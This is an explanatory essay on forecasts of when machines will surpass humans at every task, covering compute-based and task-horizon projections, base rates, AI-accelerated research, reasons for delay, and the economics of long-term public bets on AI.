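Software is the work that AI companies have handed over to AI the most. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for each workday of human labour. The companies reported these figures about their own products, and an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. Even so, the figures contrast with the answers from 2023, when respondents named computing more often than any other field as the last to be automated.

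Writing code is only part of a programmer's or researcher's job, and "every task" includes the rest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023, and sometimes beat the experts. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve given hours or days. An employer might find such a system good value and give it most of the work, but it would not yet meet the 2016 definition, which covers those debugging problems too.

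Mertens and colleagues have the broadest figures for written work across the economy. In the second quarter of 2024, leading models produced minimally acceptable work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on more than 70%. If progress continues at that pace, which the team treats as a fast scenario, leading models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the study's tasks by 2030. The 2016 definition is stricter, requiring machines to outdo people. When the test was to beat an average worker's output, the 41 models succeeded only 27% of the time, although this figure includes older and smaller models. On that test, leading models are projected to reach 78% to 91% in 2030.

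Mertens and colleagues also find that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it keeps doing so, going from 2% failures to 1% will take as long as going from 40% to 20%. The last few percentage points could therefore take many years even if progress never slows. (People make mistakes as well, so machines don't have to reach zero.)

Earlier rankings of how hard tasks are for machines can be unreliable, and mathematics is a good example. In 2016 respondents expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within 6 years, but to need 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, and 43 to produce theorems worth publishing in top journals. By 2023 the estimate for publishable theorems had fallen to 22 years. Erdil argues that past scores are a poor guide to tasks that AI can barely do yet, citing the jump in mathematical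 performance that came when developers let models use more computing time on each answer.

In physical work such as driving, rare cases can remain a problem after machines have learned to handle ordinary ones. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes how Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service, coped when the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service.

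Waymo also pays people about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. A car that drives itself through a city is an excellent product, but if it needs someone to shut its door, it is not an "unaided" machine that can do everything a taxi driver does.

### Can robots learn to use their hands?

Housework, building trades and surgery all depend on dexterity. Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics for 50 years, is the best-known pessimist about robot dexterity. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to work close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical system.

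Brooks doubts in particular that humanoid robots will learn dexterity from video of people at work, as some of their makers hope. A video of someone threading a needle or peeling an egg shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when the egg starts to slip, and people rely on such sensations all the time. More video would not help, because none of it records touch. On this view the success of language models is a misleading precedent, because text does contain most of what a model needs to learn about writing.

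Researchers who train robots reasonably reply that robots can learn from more than video. A person can steer a robot through a job by remote control while it records its own camera images, joint positions and motor forces. The robot can then practise, in simulation or on real objects, and learn from its successes and failures. Remote control also helps test whether a robot's body is good enough for a job. If an operator who feels nothing through the controls can get a robot to fold a shirt, its body is good enough, and it lacks the skill to control itself.

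This reply works for tasks that people can do well by remote control. It is less convincing where the operator is slow or clumsy, because the limited sense of touch may be the reason. The laundry task in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) also requires speed. The robot must fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", so one that takes five minutes over each shirt would fail. The standard for surgery is higher still, because a surgeon must also cope with a rare emergency in which a mistake can kill the patient. The 2016 respondents put surgery at 2053, 26 years after truck driving.

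Erdil warns against concluding much from how badly robots perform today. He notes that a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and image generation, because hardly anyone thought AI might soon do them. A similar list made today could be just as wrong about robots. But he also expects movement and perception to be among the last abilities to reach human level, because evolution has given people very efficient algorithms for them, while there was little selection pressure for scientific reasoning. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse.

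But his argument from the brain covers only cognitive tasks. A robot running a brain-like algorithm would still need a strong, sensitive and durable hand, and under the 2016 definition it would have to cost less than the worker. Meeting these requirements is partly a problem of materials and manufacturing, which a better learning algorithm doesn't automatically solve.

If machines come to do most research, they may indirectly help robots match the human hand, because they can work on motors and artificial skin as well as on software. The LessWrong post similarly objects that a delay caused by physical work would mean more than 50 years of AI-assisted robotics research before robots matched the human hand. That does seem long, although researchers would still have to build the hands and wear them out in tests, which takes time however clever the designer is. Brooks's prediction covers only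 the ten years to the end of 2035, so he could be entirely right and robots could still have good hands by 2050.

A forecaster who accepts most of this might give machines an 80% chance of mastering all desk work by 2050. Suppose the chance of good robot hands by then is 40% if machines have mastered desk work and 10% if they haven't. The chance of good hands is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%, and the chance of both is 0.8 × 40% = 32%. These numbers are only illustrative, but for anyone whose own are similar, the chance that machines master every task is almost the same as the chance of good robot hands.

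## What reasons do forecasters give for an earlier or a later date?

Some forecasters project trends in computing power or in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Others start from how often people have succeeded at comparably hard projects. Many forecasters who give early dates also assume that AI will speed up its own development, while many who give late dates assume that present systems lack something important. Nearly all these arguments are about work done at a computer, so a forecast for every task must also allow time to develop robots that can do physical work.

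### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, completed a draft report, usually called "Bio Anchors", forecasting when "transformative" AI would be developed. This meant a trained model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. Cotra treated computing power as the main obstacle. She estimated how much computation training such a model would take with 2020 methods, then projected when a developer could afford it.

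She estimated the amount of computation from the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence. It isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so she made several estimates and weighted them, according to a 2022 Epoch AI summary.

| What the estimate assumes | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
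| A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network as fast as the brain, with one adjustable number per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| As much computation as all nervous systems performed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
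| Much more than any of these estimates | No figure | 10% |

The feedback time is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. A model that answers true-or-false questions can get feedback after each sentence. One learning to run a company might need years of experience, so each piece of feedback would take far more computation. Cotra considered the feedback time the largest uncertainty in her report.

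Cotra then projected three trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. After 2025, the money available for one training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

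In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, mainly because she had lowered the target. She had originally pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought a system that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it could soon build systems to do the remaining work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI since the 1990s, rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he thinks they also use computation too differently. The amount of computation AGI needs also depends on how well its builders understand intelligence, which nobody can predict from a graph. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar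 forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

A defender of Cotra's method can use the brain to set rough limits on how much computing power is needed. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes that even the computing power in her high-end estimates will probably become affordable this century if the trends continue. The exact figure matters less if computing power grows from too little to run a brain-sized model to more than cautious estimates require. This argument supports a date within this century better than it supports a date as early as 2050.

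### The input that was wrong

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) uses six years of data since Cotra's forecast to identify which of her inputs was furthest off. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared forecasters' assumptions with figures from Epoch AI. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, but most of his criticisms apply to both models.

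Cotra and Davidson expected "effective" computing power, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and prices, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra's most heavily weighted estimate, 3 × 10³⁴, is 300 billion times as much. In a simplified calculation where effective computing power grows *g*-fold each year, closing that gap takes log(3 × 10¹¹) / log(*g*) years.

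| Inputs | Computing, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Combined | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21 |
| Computing corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 17 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 12½ |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11 |

Counting from 2020, the gap closes in 2041 with the original inputs and in 2031 with the corrected ones. Cotra's median is later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow. Correcting only the input for algorithms makes the date more than eight years earlier, about twice the effect of correcting the input for computing.

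Cotra found only one study that suited her purpose. It showed that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, whereas developers of leading models still had many improvements to find. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input.

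With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. A few corrected inputs can therefore move the date by 13 years, though this doesn't show that the method works, since AGI hasn't arrived. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure shaped Cotra's 2050 date, and suggests that if she had used a faster rate for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replies that she had little choice about the rate because there was only one usable study. The commenter answers that in 2022 she found about five other reasons for an earlier date, so she had other inputs she could adjust. Nobody can prove the suspicion, but forecasters can reduce the risk of such adjustments by publishing their inputs before they calculate a date.

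### Longer and longer tasks

The research organisation METR measures what AI systems can already do, without comparing them with the brain. It gives a system tasks that take a skilled person from seconds to many hours, then works out how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's task horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%.

Cotra, who now works at METR, describes the recent trend in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but closer to every four months from 2024 on.

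A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Reaching 2,000 hours from 16 takes about seven doublings (16 × 2⁷ = 2,048). At one doubling every four months, that would take 28 months, until September 2028. At one every seven months, it would take 49 months, until June 2030. These dates are less than two years apart, so the choice of rate can't explain why one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2050.

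A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and requiring a higher rate pushes the date back. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates when AI will be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 170 days, that would happen in 2029, about four years after the forecast. Redwood, which works on AI safety, has little confidence in a projection that long. Growth in computing power may slow by then, but task length may also start to grow faster than exponentially.

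METR tests mainly software work because it needs tasks that it can give to every system in the same form and score automatically. Automated tests can check a program, but a person has to judge whether a negotiation or a term of teaching went well. Being easy to score also makes software easier for AI to learn. Erdil notes that clear measures of success help developers train a model by trial and error. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports impressive results on very large software jobs that are easy to check. Horizons on work that is hard to check could be much shorter.

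The longest measurements are also unreliable. METR's test suite has 19 tasks that it thinks would take a person more than eight hours, but it has timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 14. In the original suite, it had timed people on 148 of 169 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long tasks at least once in six attempts, which leaves few that could distinguish it from a stronger system. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

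Even a perfect measurement of a 2,000-hour horizon would be hard to interpret. Ten thousand primary-school arithmetic problems might take someone 83 hours, but they aren't an 83-hour task in the usual sense, because each takes 30 seconds and none depends on the others. Cotra thinks many long projects are partly like this. A month of software work can usually be divided among several people, unlike an hour spent tracing one fault. If projects split cleanly enough, AI systems that could reliably handle 80-hour tasks could together complete a project of any length, so the 2,000-hour target would be too demanding.

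Cotra doubts that projects split so cleanly. People on a team need a sense of the whole project, and dividing six months of work into pieces that can be done without that context might itself take two months. She still expects horizons on the kind of software task METR uses to pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, up from the 24 hours she predicted in January.

### Base rates

Someone who distrusts these trends can start from the number of years in which people have tried to build human-level AI and failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the 18th century. It treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, then adjusts for the failures so far. After *n* failed trials and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

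*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Researchers founded the field of AI at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as one failed trial at building machines that surpass humans at every task, there have been 70 failures, and 24 trials remain before the end of 2050. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 24/95 chance, or about 25%, of success by that date.

The answer depends heavily on the start date. A forecaster might argue that serious attempts began only around 2012, when AlexNet showed how well large neural networks could work. Neither date is obviously right, but the later one leaves only 14 failures and raises the chance by 2050 to 24/39, or 62%.

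Davidson addressed this problem in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, two years before his model of computing power. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. His main objection to Laplace's rule was that it would have been far too optimistic about such a hard project when the field was founded. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years.

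Davidson therefore chose a more plausible chance for the first year and kept the rest of Laplace's reasoning. If that chance is 1/*k*, the formula becomes

*m* / (*n* + *m* + *k* − 1).

He chose *k* by looking at groups of past cases that resemble the project, called reference classes. These included famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that a serious research field had set out to build. He settled on roughly 1 in 300 for the first year, with 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as reasonable alternatives.

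| Start date | Failures so far | Chance by 2050, Laplace's rule | Chance by 2050, first year 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 25% | 6% |
| 2000 | 26 | 47% | 7% |
| 2012 | 14 | 62% | 7% |

With Davidson's first-year chance, the start date hardly matters, because a few dozen more years of failure barely lower the estimate for a project that was unlikely to succeed quickly. The reference class used to set that chance matters much more. With a start in 1956, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives a 12% chance of success by 2050, and 1 in 1,000 gives 2%.

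Counting years also treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2026. Davidson considered counting researchers' working time or computing power instead. If research effort has always grown by 10% a year and continues to, the next 24 years will contain almost nine times as much effort as all the years before. Under Laplace's original rule, with a small unit of effort as the trial, the chance by 2050 then rises from 25% to about 90%. The effect is much smaller with Davidson's starting chances. Counting years gave him about 4% for AGI by 2036, and after considering the other ways of counting, his central estimate was 8%.

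Erdil applies a similar idea to the search for an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and people have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ on the same search. He assumes that each tenfold increase up to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to bring success, and that the total people have used will grow about a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that growth covers three of the 15 remaining tenfold increases, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the approach is wrong, though he thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

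Counting failures ignores how close anyone has come to success. A forecaster who used only Laplace's rule would give the same 25% in 2026 however capable the best AI program was. Davidson argues that the figure should be a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts for other evidence. Someone who starts at 6% must identify strong evidence to reach 50% by 2050. The trends in computing and task horizons may well be strong enough, but a forecaster who relies on them can't also treat the 6% as independent support for a late date.

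### AI that speeds up AI research

Many forecasters who give early dates expect the trends to accelerate. If AI does part of the work of improving AI, researchers will find better algorithms sooner. The improved systems can then do more of the work, which speeds up the next improvement. When Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, its median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

Whether the process keeps going depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose AI makes a laboratory's software 10% better, and the better software produces a further gain *f* times as large, which in turn produces another. Adding them up gives

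10% × (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …).

If *f* is 0.5, the gains shrink and total 20%, double the original improvement. If *f* is 1 or more, the loop sustains itself and the gains continue until something else runs out, such as chips for experiments. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that AI research had not yet reached that point. AI can still bring the date forward considerably while *f* is below 1, but forecasters who rely on runaway progress have to assume that *f* will rise.

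The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the most detailed model of this process. The model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group originally extrapolated METR's horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 the group began to rely more on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' coding.

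Kokotajlo's figures illustrate the simplest version. He estimates that uplift is now 2, meaning that engineers code twice as fast with AI as without it, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. He thinks each doubling takes five months, so the growth would take 21 months, until roughly May 2028.

Estimates of present uplift vary widely. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, but they may be overestimating how much AI helps them. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, but METR believes this is too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. With the other figures unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives 13 months, and a starting uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months, or May 2029, which is still before 2030.

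The group's full model gives a little less certain forecast. With inputs chosen by another member, Brendan Halstead, it gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead considers this overconfident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%. All the forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Government restrictions on training or a company's decision to pause would make the dates later.

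An Automated Coder also falls well short of the AGI definitions used in surveys. Speeding up coding alone has a limited effect on AI research, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 52.5% as long as before, so the work goes less than twice as fast.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress reply that AI will take over those parts as well. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas were promising. The tests used only questions with checkable answers, so they may overstate AI's ability, as software tasks do. Even if AI became very good at choosing experiments, running them would still require chips.

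Cotra gives about a 10% chance that AI research becomes fully automated during 2026, by which she means that dismissing all the human technical staff would slow it by no more than a quarter. She thinks full automation is much more likely within three to five years. In her view, AI systems still lag behind human researchers in judgement and creativity, but she no longer sees a solid trend that rules it out soon.

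### Reasons for delay

Forecasters who give later dates often start from the argument that AI systems can't keep learning on the job as employees do. Someone who has spent a year in a job knows which customer always pays late and which rule everyone ignores. A language model learns during training, and its developers then usually keep it fixed. It can read notes from earlier work, but that is a poor substitute for having learned the job. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave this limitation as one reason for putting AGI about a decade away.

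Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models learn too little about how the physical world works to reach human level, however much text or computing power they are given. He thinks researchers need a different kind of system that learns to predict what happens around it and plans its actions accordingly. If he is right, the trend in task horizons could continue for a while and then level off, and forecasters would have no existing trend for predicting when the replacement will arrive.

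Evidence from business gives these doubts some support. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review by a careers-advice charity, reports that AI still struggles to run a business despite rapid gains in coding and mathematics. Running a business requires remembering mistakes and handling situations that no test designer planned, which may be why good test scores haven't carried over.

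The main reply is that similar claims about what AI lacks have turned out to be wrong. Erdil cites an influential 2013 economics paper in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write instructions for every contingency. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written such instructions. This record is a good reason to doubt claims that AI will never learn on the job, but a weaker reason to expect it to do so by 2030, since a solvable problem can still take 20 years to solve.

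Other forecasters accept that present methods work but doubt that developers can keep increasing the computing power behind them. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, came from giving them longer to think. Developers could extend the thinking time quickly because it started out very short. Another hundredfold increase would require a hundred times as many chips for each answer, and manufacturers can't expand production that fast. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied how AI progress depends on computing power, expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

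Training faces a similar limit. If the computing used for the largest training runs keeps growing 3.6-fold a year and prices fall as Cotra assumed, spending has to grow about 2.7-fold a year. A company that now spends $1 billion on a run would be spending $300 billion, about 1% of the American economy, in less than six years. Longer training runs can hold down the cost for a while, but a model that took several years to train would be out of date when it was finished.

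AI developers could run short of electricity before they run short of money. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. If the power needed for the largest training runs doubled every year, a developer that needed one gigawatt now would need 32 in five years. Companies can spread a run over several sites, and chips are becoming more efficient, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

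Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost growth. If computing power grew by only 30% a year while algorithms kept improving threefold, effective computing power would still grow 3.9-fold a year, slightly faster than Cotra expected in 2020. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

Investors might also lose patience. A commenter on Alexander's review objects that he ignores the possibility of another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. Alexander thinks a crash would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google could hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. Another commenter points out that a crash would also discourage investment in chip factories, so the total amount of computing would grow by a roughly constant amount each year instead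 of exponentially. This argument is stronger, because the trend-based forecasts depend on exponential growth.

Slow adoption is a poor reason for a late date under most of the definitions in use, because adoption would come after the date that the surveys ask about. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, and he guesses that AI will take ten.

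### What separates 2030 from 2050

Forecasters disagree most about whether present methods are enough. Those who give a date around 2030 usually think that more computing power, better algorithms and AI's help with research will supply whatever is still missing, including the ability to learn on the job. Those who give a date around 2050 think this will probably take at least one new idea, and nobody can predict when that will come by extrapolating from trends.

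This assumption can account for the whole 20-year gap. Suppose Eva and Femi agree that, if present methods are enough, machines have a 60% chance of mastering all desk work by the end of 2030 and are certain to do so by 2050. They also agree that, if present methods aren't enough, the chance of success is 2% a year from 2027 on, which comes to 8% by 2030 and 38% by 2050. They disagree only about how likely present methods are to be enough. Eva says 80%, which gives an overall chance of about 50% by 2030. Femi says 20%, which gives about 50% by 2050.

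Eva's chance by 2030 is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 8% ≈ 50%. Femi's chance by 2030 is 18%, and it reaches 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50% in 2050. Their medians are 20 years apart, although they accept the same trends and the same odds of a breakthrough.

Femi's date also depends on the 2%, which has much less evidence behind it than the trends. If Femi used Davidson's 6% by 2050 instead of 38%, Femi's chance by 2050 would fall to 25%, and the median would move into the 23rd century. Eva's forecast would barely change, because Eva doesn't expect the breakthrough to be necessary.

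## What can a bet that runs until 2050 or 2051 tell us?

There appears to be no public bet on whether machines will surpass humans at every task by 2050 or 2051. One of the longest bets on AI, between the economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, runs to the end of 2044. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year by then is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000.

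Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for better or worse, and he wins the bet in either case. He believes he would have lost the same bet in every earlier 20-year period. Caplan expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

Fourfold growth in 20 years requires an average of 7.2% a year. Machines could meet the 2016 survey definition without causing such growth, for example if governments restricted their use. A war could also halve output even if AI played no part in it. The bet is about economic upheaval, which is easier to measure than whether machines can do every task.

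### Why bet at all?

Long Bets, an online register of public wagers, opened in 2002 with a feature in *Wired* magazine, *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002). In it, Kevin Kelly, one of the site's founders, argues that bets sharpen people's reasoning, put off those who aren't serious and make it harder for losers to forget what they predicted. His main example is a bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich made in 1980 with Julian Simon, a critic of environmentalism, that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. They fell by almost half. Kelly thinks this small bet had more influence than anything Simon wrote.

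Betting also forces people to specify details that a prediction such as "explosive growth by the early 2030s" can leave open. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that American output per person would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows what the two sides had to settle during about two days of negotiation on the social network X. A rebound from a deep recession could produce 15% growth without AI, so they agreed to measure growth from the previous peak. Statisticians might one day count AI systems as part of the population, so the terms count only humans.

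LessWrong's *Betting* argues that people should usually either accept a bet that looks profitable on their stated beliefs or change those beliefs. If Ana says that machines have a 50% chance of mastering every task by 2050, but won't risk $100 to win $400 on it, she may not really believe the 50%.

People often refuse to bet. In *Betting on Bets*, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker describe three years of collecting scientific wagers from AI researchers for a magazine column. Everyone they met liked the idea, but almost nobody made a bet. The column also included ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz for others to challenge, but nobody did. If nearly everybody refuses to bet, a refusal is weak evidence of what any one person believes.

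A small fee may not discourage loose claims much either. Long Bets charges $50 to publish a prediction, which others can then bet against. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the writer Gwern counted more than three times as many false predictions as true ones among those that had expired by 2017. People who offer a bet at even odds should think they have a better than 50% chance of winning, so as a group they were badly overconfident. But most of them had paid only the fee and staked nothing on a bet, so this is weak evidence about people who actually bet.

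### What the odds reveal

As with Ana's 4:1 bet, we can infer from the accepted odds only a minimum or maximum for the probability each side assigns, assuming that both want to make money. In the growth bet, MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so its members should put the chance of 15% growth above 20%, and Moll and Ho should put it below 20%.

A bet at lopsided odds is much more informative about one side's beliefs than the other's. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet in which Miles Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000 for charity. He needs a chance of about 91% to break even, so the bet shows that he is very confident. Gary Marcus, on the other side, needs only about 9%, so he could reasonably accept the bet even if he expected to lose. This supports the note Marcus and Brundage added, which asks readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

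Refused offers could narrow the range. If Ana accepted a bet that breaks even at 20% and turned down the same bet at 40%, her estimate of the probability would probably be somewhere in between. But people seldom publish the offers they turn down, and they may have other reasons for saying no.

Bettors often aren't trying to make money, as a programmer who wrote the original software for Long Bets pointed out in a reply to *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, a critical article about the site. In 2008 the investor Warren Buffett bet that an index of American shares would beat a selection of hedge funds. The programmer says that the stake was trivial to Buffett and that he made the bet to prove a point in public. A public figure may care more about attention than about the stake and accept a bet with poor odds, or may care more about avoiding embarrassment and refuse a bet with good odds.

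Even the result of a bet, after 24 years of waiting, is weak evidence about who was the better forecaster. Suppose Ana gives machines a 60% chance of surpassing humans at every task by 2050, Ben gives them 30%, and an observer trusts the two equally. If machines succeed, Ana gave that outcome twice the probability Ben did, so the observer should now favour her forecast by 2 to 1. If they fail, Ben gave that outcome 70% and Ana gave it 40%, so the observer should favour his forecast by 1.75 to 1.

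### The cost of locking money away

A long bet can also be a bad investment. The Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, holds both stakes until the bet ends and keeps half of their growth to cover its costs. Each side must put up the same amount, at least $200, so the odds are always even, and a bet must last at least two years. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity. Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008) explains that paying the bettors could break laws against wagering.

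Gwern guesses that the stakes grow by about 3% a year, which he considers optimistic, while shares return about 7%. The difference is the opportunity cost, the return that the money would have earned elsewhere. If Ana stakes an amount *b* for *t* years and wins, her charity gets 2 × *b* × 1.03*ᵗ*. If she had bought shares and donated them at the end, it would have got *b* × 1.07*ᵗ*. With a chance *p* of winning, the bet is better for her charity only if

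*p* × 2 × *b* × 1.03*ᵗ* > *b* × 1.07*ᵗ*,

which means that

*p* > ½ × (1.07/1.03)*ᵗ*.

For both sides to accept a two-year bet, Ana must be at least 54% sure that machines will succeed and Ben at least 54% sure that they won't, so their estimates of the chance of success must differ by at least 8 percentage points.

| Length of the bet | Chance of winning needed | Disagreement needed |
|---|---|---|
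| 2 years | 54% | 8 points |
| 5 years | 60% | 21 points |
| 10 years | 73% | 46 points |
| 15 years | 89% | 77 points |
| 18 years | 99% | 99 points |
| 24 years | 125% | Impossible |

After about 18.2 years, money in shares has grown to twice as much as money in the fund. Winning only doubles the stake, so beyond that point even a bettor who is certain to win would do better with shares. (Gwern's table gives 99.99% for 19 years because his program didn't test values above 100%. The formula gives 103%.) A bet made in late 2026 reaches this limit around the end of 2044. If it runs to the end of 2050, about 24 years, the bettor would need an impossible 125% chance of winning to match shares.

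Different odds would not help. At 4:1, Ana's break-even chance rises from 20% to 50% over 24 years, which she might well accept, but Ben's rises from 80% to 200%. The two figures add up to about 250% at any odds, so at least one of them is above 100%.

Jeff Kaufman reaches a milder conclusion in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019). He assumes that the fund earns 7% and that the foundation takes half of this growth. On a ten-year bet of $1,000 a side, the winner's charity would get about $2,967, compared with $1,967 if the winner had invested the $1,000 instead. For betting to match investing on average, a bettor needs a 60% chance of winning at 6 years, 75% at 16 and 90% at 32, and the required chance never reaches 100%. His method gives 84% for 24 years, so a bet on 2050 is possible if one side is at least 84% sure of success and the other at least 84% sure of failure.

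Whether a 2050 bet on the site makes financial sense therefore depends on what the fund earns. Both calculations also assume that bettors want their charity to get as much money as possible, which the programmer says is rarely their aim. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's bet on the Turing test, made in 2002 and due in 2029, supports his view, because by Gwern's figures a bettor would need an impossible 140% chance of winning for the bet to make financial sense.

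### Keeping the stakes invested

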